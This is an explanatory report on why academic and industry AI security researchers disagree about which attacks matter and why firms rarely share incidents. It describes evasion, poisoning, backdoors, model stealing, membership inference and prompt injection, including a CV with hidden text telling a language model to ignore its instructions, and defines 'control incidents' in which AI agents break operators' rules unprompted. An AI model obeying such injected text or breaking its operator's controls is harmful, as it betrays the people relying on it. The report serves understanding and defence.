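# The gap between industry and academic researchers on AI security, and why firms are reluctant to share their problems

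## What AI security is and who works on it

AI security is the protection of AI systems, their data and their users against people who attack or misuse them. Researchers fooled statistical spam filters as early as 2004, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks issued by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An academic field, also called adversarial machine learning, has since developed to study attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them.

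Most of these systems, however, run inside companies. Academic researchers and practitioners (the people who build, run or secure AI systems in firms and public bodies) often disagree about which attacks matter, and firms seldom tell researchers what goes wrong. This report covers why the two sides misread each other's problems and why firms keep their own problems to themselves. The two may well be connected, since researchers who never hear about real attacks have to guess at them.

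Some of the misunderstanding begins with the name "AI security." *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety, which deals with unintended harm, from security, which deals with deliberate attacks. The two problems look alike but need different tools, which the paper illustrates with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption. But an attacker who changes the message can also recompute the checksum, so the sender needs cryptography with a secret key to guard against deliberate changes.

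In common usage, the terms "AI safety" and "AI security" overlap. The 2025 International AI Safety Report counts malicious use as a safety matter, and *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide for security practitioners, treats AI security as a part of AI safety. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, found that they also mix the terms. An engineer who reports a "security" problem in such a survey may mean a model that failed without being attacked.

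People use the term "AI security" to mean different things. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda written mainly by staff of the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND, describes how its meaning has broadened. A decade ago the term mostly covered corrupted training data and inputs that fool classifiers. Now it also covers the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), tests of whether a model helps hackers, the use of AI to defend networks, and the containment of AI agents that act against their operators. Some writers also include national security strategy. NIST's draft guidelines of December 2025 distinguish between securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and thwarting attacks that criminals carry out with AI. A professor and a bank's security chief can agree that AI security is urgent while the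 professor is thinking of doctored images and the security chief of phishing emails written by a chatbot. In the sense defined above, AI security is only the protection of AI systems themselves. Using AI to hack or defend other software is a separate subject, although many of the same people work on both.

A newer kind of event is a borderline case of AI security. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is a voluntary guide from the US standards body (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA). (These agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI.) It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or security measures, although neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. Because there is no attacker,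 a control incident is not strictly a security breach in Lin and colleagues' sense. Yet the agencies base their advice on ordinary cybersecurity practice, and the distinction will matter little to an outsider whose systems such an agent has entered.

### The main attacks

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. The altered input, called an adversarial example, is typically a photograph in the research literature, with changes too small for a person to notice but calculated to push the model towards a wrong label. Attacks outside the laboratory are cruder. US prosecutors said that a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face recognition of ID.me, an identity-checking service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Vassilev and colleagues classify both his use of wigs and the altered photographs as evasion.

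In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the data from which a model learns. Google's spam filter kept learning from new messages, so around 2016 spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail accounts to try to retrain it to let later malicious mail through. An attacker may also plant a hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor, and leave the model otherwise intact. In a 2017 demonstration, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained model then put any picture with the patch into the class the attacker had chosen.

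Model stealing means copying a model's abilities by querying it and training another model on its answers. Suppose a company sells automatic valuations of used cars. A rival could subscribe, ask for the price of several thousand cars and train its own model on the replies, without breaking into a computer. An attacker can also test attacks on the copy before trying them on the original. Researchers trained an imitation of the email protection system of Proofpoint, a security company, and used what they learned from it to get past the real system.

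Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the data come from a study of patients with a rare disease, knowing that a neighbour's record was included amounts to knowing the diagnosis. Training reduces a model's error on the training examples, so in the simplest method the attacker measures the error on the neighbour's record and concludes that the record was in the training set if the error is below a chosen threshold.

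In prompt injection, the newest of these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, so that the system follows them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. One applicant includes invisible text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, without firmly separating instructions from data.

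David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote the piece in December 2025 to correct a misunderstanding among practitioners that did not involve academics. Many experienced security professionals thought prompt injection was closely related to SQL injection, an old attack in which commands typed into a web form reach the database behind it. Programmers can stop SQL injection by forcing the database to treat the visitor's input as data. Language models may never have an equivalent fix, so he advises firms to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

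Inconsistent terminology adds to the problem. A traditional security department would usually file the NIST catalogue's "privacy" attacks under "confidentiality". Some researchers distinguish model stealing from model extraction, which can mean working out a model's internal design. Grosse and colleagues dropped that distinction from their 2022 questionnaire because they feared it would confuse respondents.

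### Threat models and access

Whether any of these attacks is worth worrying about depends on who might carry it out and with what means. Security specialists describe this in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) set out the usual scheme in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. The attacker's goal may be to make a system useless (availability), make it give particular wrong answers (integrity) or extract secrets such as training data or the model itself (confidentiality). Knowledge is what the attacker has seen of the data and the model's parameters. Capability is what the attacker can change or observe: training examples, their labels, the inputs to the finished model and its outputs.

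The job applicant with the doctored CV needs little knowledge or capability. The goal is to get one wrong answer, and the applicant only has to suspect that a language model reads the applications and submit a document, which every applicant can do. Poisoning a hospital's diagnostic model is harder, because the attacker must first find a way to alter the hospital's training data.

Researchers often describe attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, including the model's architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker can send queries and see the answers, as any customer of an online service can, but knows little or nothing else. A grey-box attacker is somewhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters. An attacker who has the parameters can calculate directly which small change to an image will most alter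 the model's answer. One who doesn't must use trial and error, or build an attack against a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. The better trial-and-error methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

Researchers study white-box attackers, who know everything about the system they target, even though few real attackers have that knowledge. This is the worst case, and a defence that holds against it should also hold against someone who knows less. Vassilev and colleagues defend the practice on those grounds, but grant that its assumptions are very strong and that black-box attacks are more practical.

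A practitioner tends to start by asking who can reach the model or its data. Research papers usually treat access as something an attacker either has or lacks, but in a firm there are degrees of access, and an employee or a client may be able to reach things that others can't. Grosse and colleagues built their 2023 survey of 271 practitioners around questions of access. They also want threat models to include cost. If an attack has a yearly probability p and would cause a loss L, a defence is worth buying only if it costs less than p × L a year. For example, an attack that would cost a firm €200,000 and has a 1% chance of happening in a given year justifies spending at most €2,000 a year on defence. Firms rarely know p, but they would know it better if they pooled their experience.

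### The groups and what they are rewarded for

University researchers advance by publishing results that reviewers consider new. A new attack on a well-known model, tested on public data, makes a good paper, but a report that fraudsters are still wearing wigs probably doesn't. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. They say researchers often publish defences tested against weak attackers, which stronger attacks then break. One team bypassed 13 published defences in a single study. Academics benefit from this cycle because the defence and its defeat both count as publications, but anyone relying on a broken defence is left vulnerable.

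Practitioners in ordinary firms answer to employers who want a service that works and stays up, and who don't promote people for preventing attacks. Of the 139 people in Grosse and colleagues' 2022 survey, nearly a quarter were machine-learning engineers and about a fifth were data scientists. Another fifth were machine-learning researchers, so some industry jobs are also research jobs. About 82% said they knew about machine learning, about a third about security, and 28.7% about adversarial machine learning. Respondents rated their own knowledge and were recruited through personal contacts and online communities. Several people declined to take part because they felt they knew too little or had never encountered the topic, so the true share with such knowledge may be lower.

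Security companies sell testing, filtering and monitoring, and they do better when customers are worried. Their findings can still be correct, but this incentive is a reason to consider who produced them. Gekker and colleagues are unusually open about the incentive, disclosing that adopting their recommendations could "expand the market for services that Irregular provides". RAND had independent reviewers check the work for this bias.

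Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. They employ their own security researchers, some of whom publish, but the labs earn their money by releasing capable models before their competitors do.

Government bodies such as NIST and the UK AI Security Institute need others to take up their advice. NIST's guidance in this area is voluntary and has an effect only if firms and researchers accept it, so NIST asks for comments on nearly everything. It released a draft of the next edition of its attack catalogue on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the new edition as focused on attacks on agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), as the draft is titled, was written by people from NIST, Northeastern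 University, the UK institute and ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices. People move between these groups and write papers together, and their incentives change when they change employer.

### Ordinary firms and frontier labs

"Industry" is a broad term that includes hospitals, banks and retailers, which use AI as one component of a production system. This is a system in live use, where filters, fixed rules, other software and human reviewers surround the model. Researchers who test the model alone may misjudge what an attack on the whole system would achieve, and the engineers who run the system may never have read the research. A firm that says nothing about attacks on its AI may be hiding them, may have had none, or may be unable to detect them.

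Ignorance is a much weaker explanation for silence at a frontier lab. The lab's specialists know the academic literature, while outsiders lack its information and computing power. Its model weights, the product of billions of dollars of research, also attract foreign intelligence services, which have little reason to care about a retailer's recommendation engine. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a lab could pay for protection against moderately sophisticated attackers within about a year, and against highly sophisticated ones within two to three. Withstanding states with billion-dollar budgets would take at least five years and government help. They expect labs to underinvest in that top level of protection because the lab would bear the cost while much of the benefit went to the rest of society. So when a lab stays quiet about a weakness, it often understands the weakness well, and some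 of what it knows could help an attacker.

The two kinds of firm also depend on each other. An ordinary company that builds its customer service on a frontier model inherits that model's flaws and usually cannot inspect them. Surveys from before 2025 include little about this. For their 2023 study, Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. That was sensible at the time, but it excluded a kind of AI user that has since become very common.

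## The view that researchers study the wrong attacks

Many practitioners and some academics think researchers concentrate on attacks that hardly anyone carries out. They mostly mean evasion attacks calculated from a model's gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the model's error would grow if each part of the input, such as a single pixel, changed a little. The critics accept that an attacker who has the gradient can use it to build adversarial examples, but they argue that someone who wants to get past a real system almost always has an easier way.

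### Early critics

Some of the first critics were prominent in the field. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty recent papers, most of them proposing defences, assumed an attacker who receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only slightly. The attacker looks for the change δ, with a size below a limit ε, that maximises the model's error on the altered image x + δ, and wins if the model then gives the wrong label. Gilmer and his co-authors, all but one of them from Google's AI research group, called these "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern".

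Real attackers have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers won't mind. A spammer needs to deliver an advertisement, but can write the rest of the message from scratch. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything up to its camera. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service that an attacker could sensibly target only with changes nobody would notice, and couldn't find one.

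Researchers' favourite example was a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. An attacker who wants a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Wind also knocks signs down, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that ignored the agreed limit on the size of changes. They used the best available defence for a standard set of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within that limit. When they altered the background freely but left the digit legible, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also defeated it, with a median of six queries and no knowledge of the model.

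Many such defences make the model worse at ordinary inputs. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended model was a better choice than an undefended one only if attackers of the assumed kind were present at least 7.1% of the time.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) presents a similar view from a Microsoft team that had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. The team concluded that the adversarial examples researchers most often study are "not a significant concern for real-world deployments", and that much cruder attacks were more likely and just as hard to stop. Many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For instance, if one model failed to reject an invalid input, the next ones processed data they were never built to handle.

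The surrounding system also offered protection that a test of a single model would not measure. Even attackers who knew every component and parameter seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so Evtimov and colleagues suggest that a system stop answering anyone who submits several bad inputs.

In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, a talk at the Enigma security conference, Anderson (2021) counted more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years and said that the resulting tools "often don't translate to business needs". Anderson, who then worked at Microsoft, drew on an exercise there in which a red team of staff played the attackers. In that exercise, access controls and permissions mattered most for protecting the AI systems, as they do for other software. He also blamed firms for giving so little thought to the security of their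 models.

### The 2022 case studies

These criticisms came together from 10 to 15 July 2022 at Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long computer science seminars. According to the seminar's official report, *Security of Machine Learning* by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, the organisers asked which attacks people were most likely to see in practice and how existing research attacks fell short of them. Two speakers, Antonio Emanuele Cinà and Maura Pintor, said that leading work on poisoning relied on unrealistic assumptions or did not scale to production systems. Kathrin Grosse presented her surveys of practitioners, including one who had been asked about defending models and replied, "Why do so?" When Apruzzese and colleagues presented their own paper in February 2023, they recalled that industry participants at Dagstuhl had kept saying "Real attackers guess".

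The argument continued on Twitter a week after the seminar. Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI group at the security company Sophos, wrote that adversarial examples weren't a first priority for his team. Battista Biggio, one of the Dagstuhl organisers, replied that automated testing could still reveal blind spots in a complex system. Konstantin Berlin, the head of Saxe's group, pointed out that many more common attacks already got through, and asked, "why prioritize this one?" He argued that criminals run a business, and that the expensive part for them is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common trace, not the calculation. He bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale.

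Biggio answered that he and his colleagues had never thought of getting past a real antivirus product. They had wanted to show that certain designs, such as models that learn directly from a program's raw bytes, were much less secure than others. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reprint the exchange and think both men had a point. The two sides disagreed partly because Berlin was worried about mass attacks, while academics tend to imagine a subtle attacker in their papers.

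*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has six authors, who came from two universities and from Meta, Norton and Robust Intelligence, a company that sold AI security. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". This is thin evidence, because the database contains only what people have reported, and a journalist describing a fraud would be unlikely to use either term. The researchers therefore turned to material from companies.

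Facebook's spam defences had four layers, whereas research papers on evading spam filters usually assume a single model that reads a message and immediately accepts or rejects it. The first layer looked for scripts and bots, which stopped the rapid, repeated queries that many black-box attacks depend on. The second checked whether the account was fake or stolen, and the third whether it behaved unlike a normal user, for instance by acting too fast. Only the fourth examined the content, using the kind of deep learning model that researchers usually attack.

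A spammer has to get past all four layers. If one detects a problem, Facebook may ban the account, delete the post, show a puzzle that only humans should be able to solve, or wait and see. The spammer can't tell which layer detected the problem, and the same post may get a different response the next time. An attacker who uses the model's answers to improve an input step by step therefore learns very little from each attempt.

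The second case, a phishing detector, shows that layers don't make a system secure. The detector compares screenshots of web pages with the logos and layouts of well-known companies, and passes pages to human analysts when it is uncertain. The security company that owns it let Apruzzese and colleagues see the uncertain pages from July 2022. There were 9,174 for the 40 most imitated sites. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might be adversarial examples. The detector had been uncertain about the rest for innocent reasons, such as a new logo or a changing background.

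In those 100 pages the phishers used simple tricks, often several at once, and Apruzzese and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had computed a gradient. The phishers changed the style of the company's name in 25 pages, blurred the logo in 23, cropped images in 20, and left out both the name and the logo in six. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-reading software for decades.

The sample is biased, however. A calculated attack that fully succeeded would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would not be among the uncertain cases. Inspecting screenshots by eye is also a poor way to find changes that an attacker has designed to be invisible. The study shows that simple tricks are common and often work, but it can't rule out calculated attacks.

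In 2021 a group of companies held a competition that gave contestants 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that they got past seven detectors but still looked the same in a browser. The detectors returned a probability of phishing for every page submitted. Four teams got perfect scores, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they had made.

| Place | Queries | Last submission | Method |
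|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 42 | Two people, expert changes to the pages' code |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 41 | Not published |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 12 | One person, expert changes to the pages' code |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 42 | Probably automated |

Researchers often judge how demanding an attack is by the number of queries it makes, which may not reflect the human effort involved. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used the fewest queries but may have spent up to 84 person-days on their attack, against at most 12 for the contestant in third place. The 84 is an upper limit, since the winners submitted nothing before day 31 and described their approach as "wait-and-see". The fourth team made thousands of queries, but these probably took little human effort.

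The first- and third-place teams both relied on their knowledge of web pages, which supports the claim that expertise matters more than gradients. However, the contest's rules encouraged this approach. The winners had considered copying the detectors by querying them but dropped the idea because it would have taken too many queries, which might not deter a criminal with a botnet.

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They classed 88 as adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning, although many companies keep their data in tables and use simpler models. About 63% of the 88 papers ran their tests on images, and only 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusions. One in five included an experiment on a real system. The review leaves out machine-learning conferences, where much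 of the field also publishes. Apruzzese and colleagues add that each paper is correct on its own, and that the gaps appear only when the papers are considered together.

They also found that researchers misunderstand one another. One paper used "grey-box" for an attacker who knew everything except the training data, while another called the same attacker "white-box". Two other terms cause confusion between researchers and practitioners. Academics use "evasion" for attacks on a finished model, but in security it usually means getting past a detector by any method, including poisoning the training data. "Adversarial" means little to security engineers because every problem they work on involves an adversary.

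### What an attack costs and earns

The simple tricks in the phishing pages make sense given what attackers spend and earn. Evtimov and colleagues had already asked researchers to weigh what an attacker stands to gain against the effort an attack needs. Apruzzese and colleagues use the attacker's costs and benefits as an indication of how likely an attack is, which helps the defender compare the expected loss with the cost of a defence. A firm that can't observe how often an attack happens can at least consider whether it would be profitable for the attacker.

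The following figures are invented for illustration. A criminal puts up 1,000 phishing pages and earns €20 from each one that gets past a filter. To compute altered logos, the criminal has to hire a specialist who builds a substitute for the filter and a tool to run the attack. This costs €15,000 and gets 90% of the pages through. Blurring the logos costs €200 and gets 30% through. The expected profits are:

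- computed attack: 1,000 × 0.9 × €20 − €15,000 = €3,000
- blurred logos: 1,000 × 0.3 × €20 − €200 = €5,800

Blurring the logos makes almost twice as much profit, even though it fails on 70% of the pages. The computed attack gets 600 more pages through but costs €14,800 more, so it is more profitable only if each page that gets through earns more than about €25. At €30 a page, its profit would be €12,000, against €8,800 for blurring.

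The argument from cost depends on numbers that can change. Calculation becomes more worthwhile when the target is richer or when software makes the specialist unnecessary. Reuse matters even more. If the criminal could use the same tool in ten campaigns, the €15,000 would hardly matter. Berlin in effect bet that this wouldn't happen, because the defenders would recognise the attack within hours and the criminal would have to pay for a new tool.

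The calculation also assumes that the attacker wants money. An intelligence service that wants a particular document may spend more to get it than any fraudster would. An attack that earns the attacker very little can still do the victim great harm, so a defender can't estimate the damage from the attacker's profit.

Researchers had paid little attention to costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reported in 2023 that 27% of the 88 papers they reviewed did not mention costs. Only three gave a sum in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time.

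### Defences for AI agents

The 2022 case studies concern filters and detectors. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) make the same complaint about research on language models. They warn that work on the models' robustness may repeat the mistakes of the previous decade, when researchers pursued good scores on chosen measures and produced defences that failed later tests. They criticise how researchers test as much as which attacks they pick.

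An AI agent that runs commands or edits files can do real damage if a prompt injection misleads it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) directly compares the protections researchers propose for agents with those companies use. It covers 59 academic papers and 21 production systems as of April 2026, including the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The table shows how often five kinds of protection appeared.

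| Protection | How it works | Papers | Systems, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | The user limits which folders, services or networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
| Approval at run time | The user accepts or rejects individual actions | 5 | 15 |
| Policy specification | The user writes rules for the agent | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labelling | The user marks sources of data as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 |
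| Intent anchoring | Software, usually a second model, checks each action against the user's original request | 5 | 0 |

Companies rely on the user, while some researchers have tried to remove the user from the process. Wang and colleagues explain that intent anchoring, in which a second model checks the agent's actions against the user's request, is hard to trust. Requests such as "fix this bug" are too vague for this check, and an attacker who can fool the agent may also be able to fool the second model.

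The mismatch is smaller than they make it sound. They describe intent anchoring and trust labelling as the approaches academics study most, but by their own count the two together have 13 papers, the same number as policy specification, which 14 systems use. Within policy specification, academics often design formal rule languages that ordinary developers can't write, while products such as Claude Code and Cursor accept rules in plain English. The academic version may well be safer, because the agent in these products interprets the rules with the same abilities that a prompt injection may have compromised.

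Wide use also does not prove that a protection works. Wang and colleagues treat the choices of 21 separate developers as a natural experiment that favours human control. But they also report that a single programming task can produce dozens of approval requests, which they compare to browser security warnings. Users clicked through more than 90% of those warnings without reading them. Approval requests are easy to build and let the company say that the user agreed, and either reason could explain their popularity as well as effectiveness does. Intent anchoring operates out of the user's sight, so an outside survey might miss it in a closed product.

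The comparison is good evidence that ideas pass slowly from universities to products. It is weaker evidence on whether researchers study the wrong attacks, because academia and industry are trying to stop the same attack.

### The case for studying the worst case

Researchers have long answered the charge that their attackers are unrealistic by arguing that a system's security should not depend on attackers staying ignorant, and that nobody can rule out more capable attackers in the future. They add that finding a weakness before attackers do gives defenders time to act. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this as a reason for doing the research, and agree that it is appropriate for academics to assume an attacker with perfect knowledge. They object only to the idea that a company with a limited budget should prioritize defending against that attacker.

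Some attackers can inspect the model they attack. Outsiders can't inspect the systems in the Facebook and phishing cases, but other developers publish their models or source code. Apruzzese and colleagues give the driving software OpenPilot and the language model GPT-2 as examples. Anyone who downloads such a model can compute its gradients, so the argument that attackers lack access doesn't apply to it or to products that companies build on it with little change.

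A second defence of gradients is that they are a shortcut. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), which tests a detector in live use, responds to the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients. It replies that an attacker might instead try random changes and keep whichever works best, a search that follows much the same path as the calculated attack. If so, the researcher's calculation shows where a patient guesser could end up. The paper assumes this similarity, however, and a phisher who blurs a logo isn't searching in that way at all.

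Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with parts of their joint paper on other grounds. He noted that studying tiny changes can be useful basic research into how neural networks fail, whatever its value for security. He also thought the number of errors a model makes is a poor guide to its security. An attacker cares whether an error is easy to find, works repeatedly and carries over to other models, and calculated attacks often find such errors. But Goodfellow had helped introduce the small-change game as a toy problem, in the hope that its solutions would apply to harder ones, and the joint paper concedes that they hadn't.

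Carlini, one of the best-known designers of such attacks, largely shared the critics' impatience. In *Adversarial attacks that matter*, the slides of a 2021 talk he gave while at Google, he asked "Do we have real attacks yet?" and judged earlier work by whether it had new ideas, a real target and a realistic threat model. Several examples lacked a real target or a realistic threat model. He urged researchers to keep working on attacks but to target content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers, where they would have few queries and no knowledge of the model or the software around it. Those limits would pose new scientific problems and show where existing tools fail.

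Some researchers were already moving that way. Apruzzese and colleagues praise a team that made real cars brake by projecting a flat image of a person. The cars' software correctly recognised a human shape, and the attack worked because the designers had programmed the cars to stop for anything of that shape. The 2022 Dagstuhl seminar, which produced the best-known criticism of the field's realism, also led to work on an attack that the researchers considered feasible. Dagstuhl's *Security of Machine Learning* lists *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, by Carlini and others, among the publications that resulted from the seminar.

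Others have since repeated the critics' central claim in stronger terms. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with systems that watch a network for intruders, cites Apruzzese and colleagues as saying there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to avoid detection in an intrusion. It gives this as a reason not to spend much on defences. There are other good reasons to doubt such attacks, since outsiders can't query these systems and can't change one feature of network traffic without disturbing others. But the 2022 case studies covered spam, phishing and malware rather than network intrusion, and they reported their findings cautiously.

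They wrote that only the attacker could say for certain how a suspicious page had been made. In their last sentence, they largely retract the claim in their title: "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients—but we cannot prove it yet!" They called for forensic methods to determine how someone had made an altered input from the input itself. Without such methods, even a company that keeps every phishing page it receives can't tell whether an attacker calculated a change or made a lucky guess.

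## The view that firms are not equipped to deal with attacks on AI

Firms may report few calculated attacks on their AI because they wouldn't notice them. On this view, the weaknesses that researchers study are real, but companies lack the knowledge, staff and tools to deal with them. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews published between 2020 and 2023, which describe ordinary firms before chatbots and AI agents became common at work.

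### What practitioners knew

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person, at each of 28 organisations. Most of the organisations were in fields such as cybersecurity, health care, banking and government, and 18 had more than 1,000 employees. All 28 said that the security of their AI mattered to the business, but only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Only six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem.

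The interviewers also asked which attack on a list from the research literature would hurt the organisation most. Ten answers named poisoning, six named model stealing, and only two named adversarial examples, the focus of most academic work. Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. One financial company mentioned Tay. The answers may therefore reflect Tay's fame more than a considered judgement of risk.

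The paper's numbers are inconsistent. The introduction says that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their models, but the results section says 22 of 25, because it excludes three government bodies that didn't answer the question properly. The higher count is correct only if those three also lacked the tools, though both counts come to nearly 90%. The tables of organisation types and of most feared attacks each add up to 29 rather than 28. All eight authors worked at Microsoft, which sold the kind of machine-learning services that ten of the organisations relied on.

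A survey of individuals found less ignorance, but still a good deal. For *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 83 practitioners online, after excluding students. Of these, 24% had never heard of any of the four attacks listed, which included poisoning and evasion. The questionnaire briefly described each attack, so people who knew it by another name should have recognised it. About 65% called securing their models important or very important, but they knew hardly more than the others (the correlation was 0.07). People who had worked with machine learning for longer knew somewhat more (a correlation of 0.36). The survey found no measurable difference by academic degree or company size.

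People who volunteer for a security survey are probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues, so the average practitioner may have known less than the participants. The title, however, makes one participant look more negligent than they were by quoting only part of a sentence. In the rest of it, the participant explains that the systems were mainly for research, not production.

In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 people at European firms with fewer than 200 employees to find out how practitioners picture an attack. They also approached two multinationals, which refused after internal risk assessments. The interviewers asked each person to draw how data moved through a project and mark where an attacker might interfere.

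Many of the 15 interviewees confused attacks on a model with ordinary break-ins. One started reasoning about evasion but ended up talking about access keys. Another took "backdoor" to mean a malicious software library, when the interviewers meant a behaviour hidden in the model. A third thought membership inference required logging in to the company's computers, although an attacker can attempt it with ordinary queries. A firm that makes these mistakes will rely on passwords and encryption, even though such attacks can succeed without breaking either.

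But people can understand an attack without knowing the research term for it. A participant with no training in security correctly described how someone could copy the company's model by sending it 100,000 images. Eight of the 15 participants mentioned measures that make attacks on models harder, such as human checks or regular retraining, though they had often introduced them for other reasons. An interviewee from a cybersecurity company had seen plenty of criminals exploit gaps in AI for partly automated fraud, and thought these criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning.

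Academic researchers had gaps in their knowledge too. Practitioners often described several models working in sequence, and Bieringer and colleagues want researchers to study the whole workflow instead of single models.

### Why attacks go unnoticed

For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, for about 80 minutes each. Nearly half had not known about adversarial machine learning. Only one had put a defence in place, and none monitored their models for attacks. Freelancers may know little about what a client's security department does, so the interviews are better evidence of how security problems arise than of how common they are.

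Part of the problem is that different teams handle different stages of a model's development and use. An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with data as the company collects it. The company has to catch the tampering then or during training, because the harm appears only once the product is in use. Several of the data scientists did not know how their company gathered its data, and an engineer who gathered data knew little about the models it was for. Many still assumed that internal data was safe.

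Security departments were often even less involved in work on AI. A data science manager in banking told Mink and colleagues that the manager's team had never worked on a project with the bank's security team, but still expected the security team to be the first line of defence against any attack. Yet the bank's clients could send queries to its models, and a dishonest client might use those queries to extract private data without breaking in.

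When a firm has made nobody responsible for securing its AI models, employees tend to assume that someone else is. One engineer said that protecting the model was the security programmer's job, and a data scientist left it to the web developers. Four of the 15 people in the European interviews also passed the responsibility to clients or other teams. Boenisch and colleagues found companies of every size in which nobody was responsible for securing the models.

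Companies also pass responsibility to their suppliers. Many security analysts told Kumar and colleagues that they expected popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to be secure against these attacks already. The researchers guess that the analysts trusted software from companies as large as Google and Facebook. An organisation that rented its machine learning from a cloud provider expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. One practitioner in the 2021 survey hoped that the default security of Google's and Amazon's clouds "is enough to protect my models and data". A cloud provider can protect its own servers, but it usually can't tell whether a customer's training data is genuine or how much a wrong answer would harm that customer.

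Companies also lack the records they need to investigate attacks on AI. An operating system logs events such as the start of a new program and sends them to a central system, where security staff can search for anything unusual. Kumar and colleagues report that security analysts had no comparable view of machine-learning systems, and advise developers to carry out the most harmful attacks on their own models and check that each one leaves a trace in the logs. Without such traces, investigators who suspect an attack may not know whether to examine the model file, the training data or the queries.

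Some practitioners in the Upwork interviews tracked their models' accuracy or waited for customers to complain. A sharp fall in accuracy might reveal large-scale poisoning, and an unusual number of queries might reveal an attempt to copy the model, but a few altered inputs would hardly change accuracy or the number of queries. One data scientist promised colleagues a treat if they could break a model, but such tests checked for odd inputs and ordinary errors, not deliberate attacks.

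A firm without such records learns little from a year in which it notices no attacks. Let q be the probability that someone attacks its model in a year, and d the probability that the firm would notice. If it notices nothing, the probability that an attack took place is q(1 − d) / (1 − qd). To use invented figures, if q is 20%, a firm that would notice nine attacks in ten can lower its estimate to about 2%, while a firm that would notice only one in twenty can lower it only to about 19%. One of the people whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed reasoned that poisoning was "not really a concern" because the company had not observed much of it. That reasoning is sound only if the company would have noticed poisoning when it happened. A firm that can't detect attacks also has none to report to researchers.

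### Ignoring an attack to save money

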